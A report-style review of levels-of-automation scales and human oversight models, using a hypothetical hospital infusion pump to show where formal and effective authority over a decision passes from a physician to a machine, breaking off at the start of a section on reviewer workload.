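# When control passes from people to machines: levels of automation and the point where authority inverts

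## What does it mean to share or hand over control?

Human–automation interaction is the study of how people work with machines that gather information, recommend actions or act by themselves. Much of the research comes from aircraft cockpits, air traffic control and power plants, and some from cars and hospitals. A recurring question in all these settings is whether the person or the machine controls the outcome when both contribute to a decision, and at what point control passes from the person to the machine. The operator is the person who works with the automated system and controls or checks it.

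What counts as "automation" changes over time. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a report on air traffic control, applies the word to any device that does some or all of a job people used to do. By that standard, the electric starter motor counted as automation when drivers still had hand cranks, but now people think of it as part of the car.

In a hypothetical hospital ward, a computer system reads patients' vital signs. It flags a patient whose blood pressure is falling, suggests a diagnosis of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and recommends a dose of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. It can also set the infusion pump that delivers the drug. A physician is responsible for the patient. The system is acting once it sets the pump, but if it stops at the recommendation it is decision support, which means that it gathers or analyses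 information, or recommends an action, for a person whose job is to decide.

### Dividing the work

In engineering, function allocation means deciding which jobs go to people and which to machines. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes three traditional ways to decide. Designers can give each job to whichever does it better, person or machine. They can automate everything they know how to automate and leave people the rest. Or they can compare costs and keep a person wherever a person is cheaper. The last two methods ignore what people are like, and Inagaki points out that they can leave operators unsure whether they or the automation are responsible for a job.

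The best-known attempt to compare people and machines is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951), which contains eleven statements about what each seemed to do better. Engineers later called these statements the Fitts list, after the psychologist Paul Fitts, who edited the report.

| People seemed better at | Machines of 1951 seemed better at |
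|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns | Repetitive routine work |
| Improvising and changing procedure | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning, from cases to a general rule | Doing many things at once |
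| Judgement | |

Applied literally to the ward, the list gives the dose arithmetic and the routine measurements to the system, and the diagnosis to the physician.

Fitts and his co-authors were more careful than the list's reputation suggests. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. They also treated automation as a matter of degree, describing four possible roles for people in air traffic control. The system could be fully automatic, with no human operators; automatic, with people monitoring it; semi-automatic, with people performing certain critical functions; or run by people with the help of better displays and computers.

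They particularly distrusted giving people the job of monitoring machines. They argued that people with little to do become bored and inattentive, and that a controller cannot take over sensibly in an emergency without already knowing where the traffic is. They proposed that machines monitor people instead, with equipment that would prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

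Parts of the Fitts list are out of date. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) noted that computers had by then overtaken people at chess and, under some conditions, at recognising faces and reading lips, and the list of things people do better has shrunk further since.

Some critics, whom de Winter and Dodou discuss, raise a deeper objection that would hold even if every entry on the list were up to date. They reject the assumption that a machine can take over one piece of a person's work and leave the rest unchanged. On the ward, a physician who no longer watches the monitors is spared a chore but also loses the running knowledge of the patient that came with it. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, adds that the list appeals to engineers partly because they are trained to remove variability from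 a system, and people are variable, so the list can seem to justify removing them. Fitts himself came to regret the list, and in 1962 called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a rough theory of which jobs end up automated, rather than as a method of design. They argue that machines tend to get the jobs they do better, and that no rival theory puts this so simply. That seems fair, but the list is not much help to a designer when the physician and the system can both do the job tolerably well. A replacement has been slow to arrive. In *Function Allocation*, a 2025 literature review, Idaho National Laboratory was still looking for techniques to suit modern technology.

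The list's main problem here is that it doesn't account for how the division of work changes over time. Inagaki illustrates this with an airliner whose automation can steer it sideways (lateral navigation) and up and down (vertical navigation). Pilots usually do both themselves during take-off. In the climb they may keep the steering and leave the altitude to the automation, in the cruise they often hand over both, and on the way down they may take one back. If designers had to choose one division of work for the whole of every flight, they could automate neither function, either one alone, or both, but none of these options would be practical.

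Researchers on a US Air Force project that began in 1974 were trying to put artificial intelligence into cockpits. They found cases where the pilot and the computer each chose a reasonable course of action, but the two conflicted. William Rouse, who worked on these questions at the time, later asked why a task should belong strictly to one performer when either could do it acceptably. Designers therefore need to decide who does each job and when. They also need words for the arrangements between fully manual and fully automatic control. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for this purpose in 1978.

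### Sharing control and trading it

Some of the vocabulary for these arrangements comes from work on undersea robots in the 1970s. Engineers wanted mechanical arms that could work at depths where divers were risking their lives. No computer of the time could run such an arm alone on unfamiliar jobs, so a person at the surface and a computer had to divide the control. The two can share control, working on the same task at the same time, or trade it, with one handing the task over completely to the other and perhaps taking it back later.

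A computer that shares a task can relieve the operator by making the work easier, or extend the operator by achieving more than the person could alone. On a hospital ward, for example, a computer relieves the physician when it calculates doses while the physician reads the patient's history. It extends the physician when it detects a slow drift in blood pressure that nobody at the bedside would notice.

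When control passes between a person and a computer, the computer can back up or replace the operator. As a backup, it lets a physician run a pump but takes over if the physician fails to respond to a dangerous reading. As a replacement, it runs the pump all night by itself.

Inagaki adds a form of sharing called partitioning, in which the person and the computer take complementary parts of one function, as when a driver steers while the car holds its speed. He also notes that extension can work the other way, with the person extending the machine. On some aircraft, a pilot who finds the autopilot's manoeuvre too weak can add force to the controls.

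Trading brings problems that sharing mostly avoids. Somebody has to decide when control changes hands and who receives it, and the handover can go wrong even when everybody agrees that it should happen. The operator of an experimental arm at MIT in the late 1970s could program it to take a nut off a bolt, start the program, and seize control at any moment by pulling on the control stick. But the arm had been moving while the stick stood still, so their positions no longer matched, and the software needed a separate "takeover" state to correct the mismatch. Similarly, a physician who takes back control of the pump at six in the morning may be working from a midnight picture of the patient, with no software to correct it.

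### The operator as supervisor

An operator who has handed over the moment-to-moment work usually still has a job, which *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) calls supervisory control. The operator sets the starting conditions, watches, makes occasional adjustments, and receives information from a computer that itself closes a control loop. In a control loop, a device repeatedly measures something, compares the measurement with a target, and acts to reduce the difference. If the physician enters a target blood pressure, and the system reads the actual pressure every few seconds and adjusts the pump's speed to reach the target, the system is closing the loop and the physician is supervising.

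Sheridan and Hennessy compare the computer in the middle to a knowledgeable member of staff. Like a head of department, the operator no longer does the work by hand but still has to plan it, give instructions, notice when something is off, work out why, and step in. Supervisory control therefore reduces manual work but still depends on human decisions, which can be wrong, as when a physician who no longer touches the pump chooses the wrong target.

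### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the right, by rule or by design, to settle what happens, while effective authority belongs to whoever's judgement in fact settles it. A head of department who signs whatever the staff put on the desk has formal authority, but the staff have effective authority.

A system's design can confer formal authority as firmly as written rules can. The National Research Council gives the example of the Airbus A320, whose software keeps the aircraft within set flight limits. Pilots can override this protection only by turning off certain flight control computers. On the Boeing 777, the corresponding limits are "soft", so the crew can exceed them.

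The distinction between the two kinds of authority resembles one in economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates the right to decide from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. The paper is about firms, not machines, but its explanation of how one person can have the right to decide while another has effective control applies fairly well to the ward. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but one who knows little about the matter will usually not do so, for fear of picking something worse. Approving the proposal is then sensible, so the subordinate can end up in control even if nobody is lazy or deceived.

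In their model the superior learns enough to judge a case with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the best option, worth *B*. An uninformed superior accepts the proposal of an informed subordinate, which is worth α*B* on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the two parties' preferences agree. The superior can therefore expect

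*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*,

minus the cost of becoming informed. The subordinate's proposal settles the matter in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases.

In a hospital, the physician can be treated as the superior and the system as the subordinate. If, to use invented numbers, the physician has time to study one case in five and the system has a well-founded recommendation in nine cases out of ten, the system's recommendation settles 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, of the cases, even though the physician signs every order. If the hospital hires more staff so that the physician can study four cases in five, the figure drops to 18 percent. The physician has the same formal authority in both situations but more time in the second. Aghion and Tirole accordingly list overload and urgency, both common on hospital wards, among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates.

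How worrying the 72 percent is depends largely on α. Unlike the subordinates in the model, a computer has no career to advance, but its recommendation can differ from what a fully informed physician would choose for this patient. α can loosely represent how closely the two choices match. If α is close to 1, the physician loses little by signing.

Formal authority can also move at least partly to the machine while effective authority stays with the physician. For example, a hospital might allow the system to change the pump rate without approval, but a wary physician might check each change and reset most of them.

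### Where authority might invert

In this report, authority inversion means a change after which the machine's output takes effect unless a person stops it, or after which the person acts on the machine's orders. The change can be formal or effective, meaning in the rules or in practice. Researchers have no standard definition of the point at which it happens, and the term could refer to at least five different events. The first is a rule change, such as when a pump that used to wait for a physician's approval now starts unless the physician vetoes it in time. The second is the point at which further automation makes physicians markedly worse at spotting faults or taking over. The third is when a physician who has been setting the pump by hand switches it to automatic. The fourth is when the physician still signs the recommendations but has stopped checking them. The fifth is when the system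 becomes so accurate that the physician's corrections do patients more harm than good.

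## How do the main scales of automation work?

To tell whether any of these five events has happened, researchers need to describe how much the machine was doing before and after. They usually use a level of automation, a rank on a scale of how much of a task the machine does and how much authority it has over that task. Researchers have published many such scales. The older ones cover cockpits, control rooms and cars, and the newest cover AI agents. Most draw at least partly on a 1978 report on undersea robots.

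### The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its scale of automation runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank were countering the then-popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

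The table paraphrases the best-known wording of the scale, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), and applies each level to the norepinephrine dose on the hospital ward.

| Level | What the computer does | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The physician works out the dose and sets the pump |
| 2 | Lists all the options | It shows every dose the hospital's rules allow |
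| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows three doses |
| 4 | Recommends one | It recommends a single dose |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | It sets the pump after the physician accepts |
| 6 | Carries out its choice unless the person vetoes it in time | It sets the pump in two minutes unless the physician cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | It changes the dose and notifies the physician |
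| 8 | Acts, and reports only if the person asks | The physician has to look the change up |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | It notifies the physician only of changes its software rates as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It runs the pump with no input from the physician |

Only some of these steps change who decides the dose. From level 2 to level 4 the computer's advice gets narrower, but nothing reaches the pump until the physician acts. If the physician doesn't respond to the computer's proposal, the computer does nothing at level 5 but carries out the proposal at level 6. From level 7 to level 9 the computer always acts by itself, and the levels differ only in how much the physician finds out. Because the scale combines advice, consent and reporting in a single ranking, a system at level 8 is not twice as automated as one at level 4 in any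 useful sense.

The levels also describe formal authority, which can differ from effective authority in either direction. Suppose a hospital disciplines physicians who depart from the recommended dose. The system is still at level 4 because it only recommends, but in practice it largely determines the dose.

The ten levels are also limited to choosing an action and carrying it out. They leave out the work that comes before, such as reading the patient's blood pressure and working out what is wrong.

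### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman and his co-authors divided a task into four stages, based loosely on how people process information: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high, so a system gets four ratings.

The hospital system works at all four stages. It gathers information when it reads the vital signs and flags a falling blood pressure, and its level here is high because nobody has to ask it to. It analyses information when it suggests sepsis. Its level at this stage is fairly low if it offers sepsis as one of several possible diagnoses, and higher if it shows only its own conclusion. It selects an action when it recommends a dose, which is level 4 on the older scale. It carries out an action when it sets the pump. If a nurse sets the pump by hand, this stage is manual.

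The four ratings can vary more or less independently. A hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and leave the treatment to the physician. It could also do the reverse, so that once the physician enters a diagnosis of sepsis, the computer picks the dose from a fixed protocol. A single rating would not distinguish these two arrangements, although the physician does quite different work in each.

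Parasuraman and colleagues also offered the model as a way to choose levels. The designer picks a provisional level for one stage and considers how it would affect the operator's mental workload and situation awareness, which means knowing the system's current state, what that state means and what is likely to happen next. Complacency and the loss of manual skill also count against a level. The designer then considers the machine's reliability and the harm a wrong decision would do, adjusts the level, and moves on to the next stage.

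On the ward, this reasoning would support a high level of automation for reading vital signs, because a physician who doubts a reading can often check it at the bedside. It would support a lower level for choosing and delivering the dose, where a mistake goes straight into the patient's bloodstream. Parasuraman and his co-authors called their model an objective basis for such choices. That seems too strong, because two designers could follow the procedure and still disagree about how much situation awareness a hospital should give up for a given reduction in a physician's workload. The model has no rule for that trade-off.

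### Splitting up the choice

Mica Endsley and David Kaber divided the work differently in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They listed four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. The person, the computer or both can perform each function. Endsley and Kaber named ten of the many possible combinations.

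| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
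| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

This scale improves on the earlier ones mainly by separating generating options from selecting one. In a rigid system, the physician picks the treatment, but only from the computer's list. This arrangement fits poorly on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because the list of options at level 2 is supposed to be complete.

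The computer's role doesn't grow steadily from one level to the next. Going from level 6 to level 7 gives the computer all of the generating of options but removes its part in selecting one. Whether a physician gains or loses control depends on whether generating the options matters more than choosing among them, which could easily differ between a routine infection and a rare one. Performance doesn't necessarily follow the order of the levels either. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, performance was worse when people and the computer generated options jointly than when either did it alone.

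*Situation awareness and the future of automation*, a later set of slides by Endsley, treats the level of automation as one design choice among several. Designers set it separately for each function, such as recognising objects or guiding a vehicle, and it can change during the work as needs change. By that account, it makes little sense to ask for a single level for an aircraft or a ward.

### Ranking systems by degree of automation

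Comparing experiments that used different scales requires a common measure. For a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues, including Christopher Wickens, used the degree of automation, which combines stages and levels. This measure is ordinal, meaning that it ranks systems without measuring the distance between them.

Their ranking depends on three postulates, all of which assume that everything else is equal:

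1. A higher level within a stage is more automation.
2. A later stage is more automation.
3. Higher levels combined with more automated stages are therefore also more automation.

Under the first postulate, a ward computer that gives a single diagnosis is more automated than one that lists five. Under the second, a computer that recommends a treatment is more automated than one that gives the same amount of help with the diagnosis. Under the third, adding an automatic pump to a system that already diagnoses and recommends treatment makes the system more automated.

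The postulates don't rank two systems when one has the higher level at an early stage and the other has the higher level at a later stage. Suppose system A announces a single diagnosis, so it does more of the analysing, but it offers no help with treatment. System B lists several diagnoses and several treatments, so it does more of the selecting.

It is tempting to settle this by adding up points. Score each stage 0 if it is manual, 1 if its level is low and 2 if its level is high, in the order gathering, analysing, selecting and carrying out. If both systems gather information at a high level, then

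A = 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 4, and B = 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4,

which is a tie. But the scores only have to put manual below low and low below high. If a high level scores 3 instead of 2, A wins by 6 to 5. If a low level then scores 2 instead of 1, B wins by 7 to 6. All three scorings respect the same order, so the result comes entirely from the choice of numbers. Adding them up would make sense only if somebody had measured the distances between levels and between stages, and Onnasch and her co-authors had no confidence that anyone could.

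None of their 18 experiments involved this kind of comparison, so the problem did not affect their ranking. A hospital choosing between A and B would face it immediately.

### The driving levels

The most widely used scale today is probably J3016, a standard for driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At each of its six levels, numbered 0 to 5, it assigns particular duties to the driver or the system.

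| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over if the system can't cope | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1. Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Some conditions |
| 2. Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Some conditions |
| 3. Conditional automation | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Some conditions |
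| 4. High automation | System | System | System | Some conditions |
| 5. Full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

At level 2 the car may steer and keep its speed for an hour without help, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At level 3 the driver can stop watching but has to be ready to take back control. Levels 4 and 5 divide the duties in the same way and differ only in where the system can operate. A level describes the feature in use rather than the whole car, so one car can be at level 2 on a motorway and level 0 in the next village.

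The standard assigns duties, which gives regulators and manufacturers something definite to refer to. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, cites the standard as proof that regulators can base safety rules on a scale of levels.

The standard also excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, though both act on the car's speed or steering, as Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. A car that brakes on its own while the driver is pressing the accelerator can therefore be classed as level 0. This exclusion may be a reasonable way to keep the standard simple, but a driver at level 0 can still briefly lose control of the brakes to the machine.

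### Levels for AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses one or more AI models to take actions, such as browsing websites, editing files or running code. People who write about agents have adapted the idea of levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. It names each of its five levels after the user's role.

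The example at every level is a user asking an agent for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The agent has the same model and tools each time.

At level 1 the user is an operator (in a narrower sense than usual), who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes lines of code, but it does only what the user has asked for or approved. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the work. For example, the agent might read the reports while the user analyses the data. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.

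At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can comment, pause the work or request changes, but may be unable to take direct control or edit the results. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it meets an obstacle it can't get past or a risk specified in advance. At level 5 the user is an observer.

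Readers who know Sheridan and Verplank's scale may misread Feng's term "approver." At Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, the computer waits for a person to approve its choice, but the approver at Feng's level 4 never sees most of what the agent does. "Consultant" is also ambiguous. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, presents Feng's levels alongside an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues. Feng's consultant is a person, while Morris's is an AI that waits for a person to call on it. A company that reports having "consultant-level" agents could therefore mean either that its staff lead the work or that its agents do.

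Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a choice the developer makes, separate from what the agent is able to do. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple program that only does arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unwatched. This distinction is useful because people often treat each more capable model as automatically a step up the scale. But Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI system, which makes it harder to tell how much control people have, since the approver for a level 4 agent may itself be a machine.

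Feng and his co-authors propose that an independent body issue certificates of an agent's autonomy. The TrustX framework already uses their levels and requires stricter governance at the higher ones.

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, rank agents by what they may do to a working system. Their survey covers AI that helps keep online services running. The level depends on the strongest thing a system does without a new human decision. Suppose that a new release of a payment service is using up memory and slowing down purchases:

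| Level | What the system may do | In the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| L0. Offline analytic | Score or rank the data people give it | Ranks the components most likely to be at fault |
| L1. Copilot | Retrieve, explain and recommend | Suggests undoing the release, which an engineer then does |
| L2. Read-only investigator | Choose for itself what to look up | Searches the records until it traces the fault to the release |
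| L3. Supervised operator | Carry out a limited action after explicit approval | Undoes the release once an engineer agrees |
| L4. Bounded closed loop | Detect and investigate problems, and take reversible actions that people approved in advance | Undoes the release by itself, within limits the engineers have set |

This scale keeps some of the logic of the four stages, since a read-only investigator may be highly automated at gathering and analysing information but can't change anything. Zhao and his co-authors also match each level with safeguards. For example, a supervised operator needs a preview of the action and a way to undo it, and a bounded closed loop needs a stop switch.

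Zhao and colleagues then rated 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen were copilots, six were read-only investigators, and only two could change the service, both within tight limits. The ratings are hard to inflate because they reflect what each system did when its developers evaluated it, not what its design might allow. But the survey covers published work up to August 2026 and leaves out general coding agents, so the count is a poor guide to how much authority companies now give agents in other kinds of work.

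### Do levels help designers?

Sheridan maintains that the 1978 report never offered its scale as guidance for designing systems, but others used it, or a similar scale, that way. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, includes a list of levels of automation from high to low.

Kaber, who had helped to create one of the main taxonomies, reviewed the results in an article that opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he took up several criticisms, including that some levels should never be used, that the levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they don't address the right design question. He also worried that experiments on levels had given inconsistent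 results.

In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) calls for more detailed descriptions of how people respond to each level, which designers could use to build finer scales. He uses the driving levels as an example and argues that level 3 should give people more to do, including navigating and also monitoring both the surroundings and the system.

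Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic simulators of complex plants, thought this was the wrong lesson. They agreed with much of Kaber's criticism and wanted to consider dropping levels altogether. They offered evidence from two industries. Several airlines had written policies that defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy, but after some experience they concluded that these policies assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management system in various combinations, and no combination is simply one step above another. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the right combination.

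The other case comes from oil drilling. At an engineering workshop in 2014, a software architect from Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, went through both the 1978 scale and Endsley and Kaber's. His technical group had reviewed the idea over its previous five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the room found it useful, and nobody said yes. This is only an anecdote, but the people in the room designed automation for a living and had given the idea a fair trial.

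One way to answer the airlines' complaint is to give each function or stage its own level, as Parasuraman's model and Endsley's slides do. This fixes the description, but Jamieson and Skraaning object that the more finely a scale describes each case, the closer it gets to a catalogue of unique cases. Designers need a scale that supports general predictions, because they want to know what will happen in a plant that nobody has built yet.

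Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels of automation can predict how people perform in complex work. Most of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis took place in laboratories, and only four used anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning found no consistent effect of automation in those four. In their own simulator study, licensed nuclear operators had better situation awareness with more automation, the opposite of the usual prediction. They concede that levels may predict performance in simple work. For complex work, they don't expect anyone to collect enough data, and they suspect that the concept of levels is itself flawed.

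Kaber still defended levels of automation because they are useful and designers have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts badly is not very useful, and that the lack of a replacement doesn't improve its predictions. They seem right about prediction. But an engineer who says that a pump "waits for approval" has said something definite, even if nobody can predict how well the physician will perform. Kaber's defence is therefore much stronger when levels are used as a vocabulary than when they are used to predict performance.

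Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends both the vocabulary and a model in which a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but makes matters worse when the automation fails. He argues that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns. Sheridan claimed less in his comment on Kaber's article, where he wrote that a science of dividing work between people and machines may be unachievable, and that designing large systems will remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error.

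Engineers are still writing new scales. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, by Ruscio, Metge and colleagues at Airbus Defence and Space, proposes another framework of levels in response to faults much like the ones Kaber discussed. They write that existing frameworks can be imprecise, omit some types of function, give little help in identifying outcomes, and work poorly when tasks move between people and machines.

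### Designing without levels

In 2012, a task force of the Defense Science Board advised the US Department of Defense to stop using levels of autonomy. It concluded that the levels drew too much attention to the computer and too little to how it works with its operator. It also thought they encouraged people to imagine that a vehicle would stay at one level for a whole mission. It recommended that designers instead ask how responsibilities should differ between phases of a mission and between the people involved, from the vehicle's operator up to the commander.

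Endsley's work partly answers this, since her levels apply to single functions and can change as the work goes on. Her article *From Here to Autonomy* also puts the operator at the centre. It presents a model of how people oversee autonomous systems, which combines situation awareness, monitoring and trust. Levels therefore don't have to draw attention away from the operator, although the task force was probably right that they often had.

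*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, was prompted by the board's report and goes further. It lists as myths the beliefs that autonomy lies along a single dimension and that levels are a sound basis for planning autonomous systems. Jeffrey Bradshaw and Matthew Johnson, who both worked on the paper, have developed an alternative with Paul Feltovich they call interdependence. Designers using it ask what the person and the machine need from each other while they work. Each should be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it when necessary.

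Two infusion pumps might both start after two minutes unless the physician cancels. One shows the new dose, the reason for it and a countdown, and has a large cancel button. The other shows a small amber light, and cancelling takes four menus. Although both are at level 6, a physician can control the first pump but would struggle to control the second in time.

Defenders of levels can accept all of this but still point out that the physician has to know what happens if nobody touches the button. Interdependence analysis improves the button but doesn't settle that question. It also takes a lot of work for each task and doesn't produce a short label that a regulator could write into a rule. The two approaches look compatible for a designer, and the harder choice is which to start with. Starting with what the physician needs to see and do seems better, because a designer who picks a level first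 can easily end up treating the display as decoration.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who studies how people use computers, argues in *Rising above the Levels of Automation* (2022) that a single scale from full human control to full computer control has limited what designers can imagine. Such a scale implies that the person loses whatever control the machine gains. He thinks good design can give both a lot of control. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure far faster than most people could, while the photographer still decides where to point it and when to press the shutter.

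The camera is a good example, but a defender of levels could describe it without much trouble. It has a high level of automation for focusing and a low level for framing, and because these are different decisions, the photographer gets better pictures and keeps plenty of control. Shneiderman's point holds for a whole activity with many decisions, and it counts against giving the camera a single number. It is much less convincing for one decision at one moment. A hospital can give its physicians better displays, more time and a bigger cancel button, but for any particular dose the pump either waits for the physician's consent or starts without it.

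## At what point does authority formally pass to the machine?

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, formal authority over a single decision passes to the machine between level 5 and level 6. Level 5 is an approval rule, so the machine's choice takes effect only if a person agrees. Level 6 is a veto rule, so the choice takes effect unless a person stops it within a set time, which is two minutes on the ward. Even when the dose, the screen and the physician are the same, a physician who does nothing blocks the dose at level 5 and allows it at level 6.

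Only the step from level 5 to level 6 removes the need for the physician's agreement. Between level 4 and level 5 the computer takes over setting the pump, but the physician still has to say yes. Between level 6 and level 7 the physician loses the chance to cancel beforehand. That loss may well matter more to the patient, since nobody can take back a drug that is already in the bloodstream, but the computer already needs nobody's agreement at level 6.

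### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about AI often loosely describe a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that computer scientists have applied "in the loop" both to someone who labels training examples when prompted by a learning system and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose sorting these cases by what would happen without the person.

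Baum and Laux define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce any output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process always produces an output when left alone, but the person can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The physician is a gate under an approval rule and a switch under a veto rule. They object that the ten-level scale presents this change of role as one more increment of automation.

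A person who steps in becomes necessary for that result. If the physician halves the dose during the two minutes, the dose the patient gets depends on the physician, as it does at level 5. The two levels differ when the physician leaves the dose alone.

In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how law treats these arrangements, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define a human in the loop more broadly, as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. They chose this definition because it matches how most regulators think, though they call it problematic. It arguably covers both a physician who approves a dose and one who cancels it, so it can't mark the step from level 5 to level 6. They describe a process with no human involvement or oversight as "off the loop", which corresponds to level 10. Other writers say "out of the loop", but human factors researchers also use that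 phrase for an operator who has lost track of what the automation is doing, which can happen to someone who approves every action.

Systems at the same level of automation can involve a person to very different degrees. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three set-ups using computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out. It treats the person as an "oracle", a source of answers that a program can consult. With trivial monitoring, the program reaches a result on every input without needing an answer. With a single endpoint action, it prepares one question, and the person's answer settles the result. With involved interaction, it can ask many questions along the way and use each answer in what it does next. An "accept dose" button is an endpoint action. A system that asks the physician about the patient's history, then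 the diagnosis, and only then the dose is much more involved, though both systems are at level 5. Chiodo and colleagues find that legal status and safety vary greatly between such set-ups.

### When a correction can take effect

Baum and Laux distinguish three times when a person on the loop can make corrections. In synchronous correction, the person can intervene before an output takes effect, as the physician can during the two minutes. In asynchronous correction, the person reviews a day's or a week's decisions and adjusts the system, which changes later doses but not the ones already given. In anticipatory correction, the person sets limits before the system acts, such as a maximum dose for patients over eighty.

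Baum and Laux count setting limits in advance as correction, rather than ordinary design, only if the limits govern a live process, suit a particular setting, and can be revised once people have seen how the system behaves. A ceiling that the ward can change after a bad week would qualify, but one that the manufacturer has permanently fixed in the pump would not. They think this kind of control may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast or too often for anyone to review each action.

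Baum and Laux class a periodic review as synchronous if it happens before the decisions take effect, however long the delay. Their example is an organisation that releases decisions only after reviewing them as a batch. This example fits their definitions badly, because a reviewer who must look at the batch before it can go out is a gate. The reviewer would be a switch only if the batch went out at a set time whether or not anyone had looked.

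Only synchronous correction can change a given decision. If a hospital replaces the two-minute window with a weekly audit, no physician can stop a particular dose, but the hospital can still say that it has a physician on the loop.

### Sign-offs and emergency brakes

Suppose a physician watches the computer prepare a dose, judges it correct and does nothing. If the hospital requires a signature before the pump starts, the pump stays off until the physician signs. Baum and Laux treat a mandatory sign-off as a gate, even when it has become routine. If the hospital requires no signature, the physician's watching doesn't affect that dose. Watching still has some value, because the physician would have stopped a bad dose.

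Automatic emergency braking acts too quickly for the driver to correct it, so even an attentive driver at the wheel isn't on the loop in the synchronous sense. But a driver who can adjust how sensitive the braking is, perhaps within legal limits, has anticipatory control over it. The same car might ask for confirmation before changing lanes and choose its own route around traffic unless the driver objects. The driver is then in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for the route, and able to influence the braking only in advance. The driver's role can therefore be described only in relation to a particular decision.

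The answer also depends on which outcome counts as the output. Suppose a computer proposes patients for intensive care and a physician has to approve each admission. No physician considers the patients whom the computer doesn't propose, so requiring approval for admissions can leave refusals fully automatic. The hospital could truthfully advertise that "a physician approves every admission", but that statement would leave out the patients who were refused without a physician's review.

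### Forty cases an hour

The two rules differ most clearly when a reviewer has too much work. Suppose forty cases arrive each hour, evenly spaced, and the computer proposes a decision on each. A proper check takes three minutes, so one reviewer can check twenty an hour.

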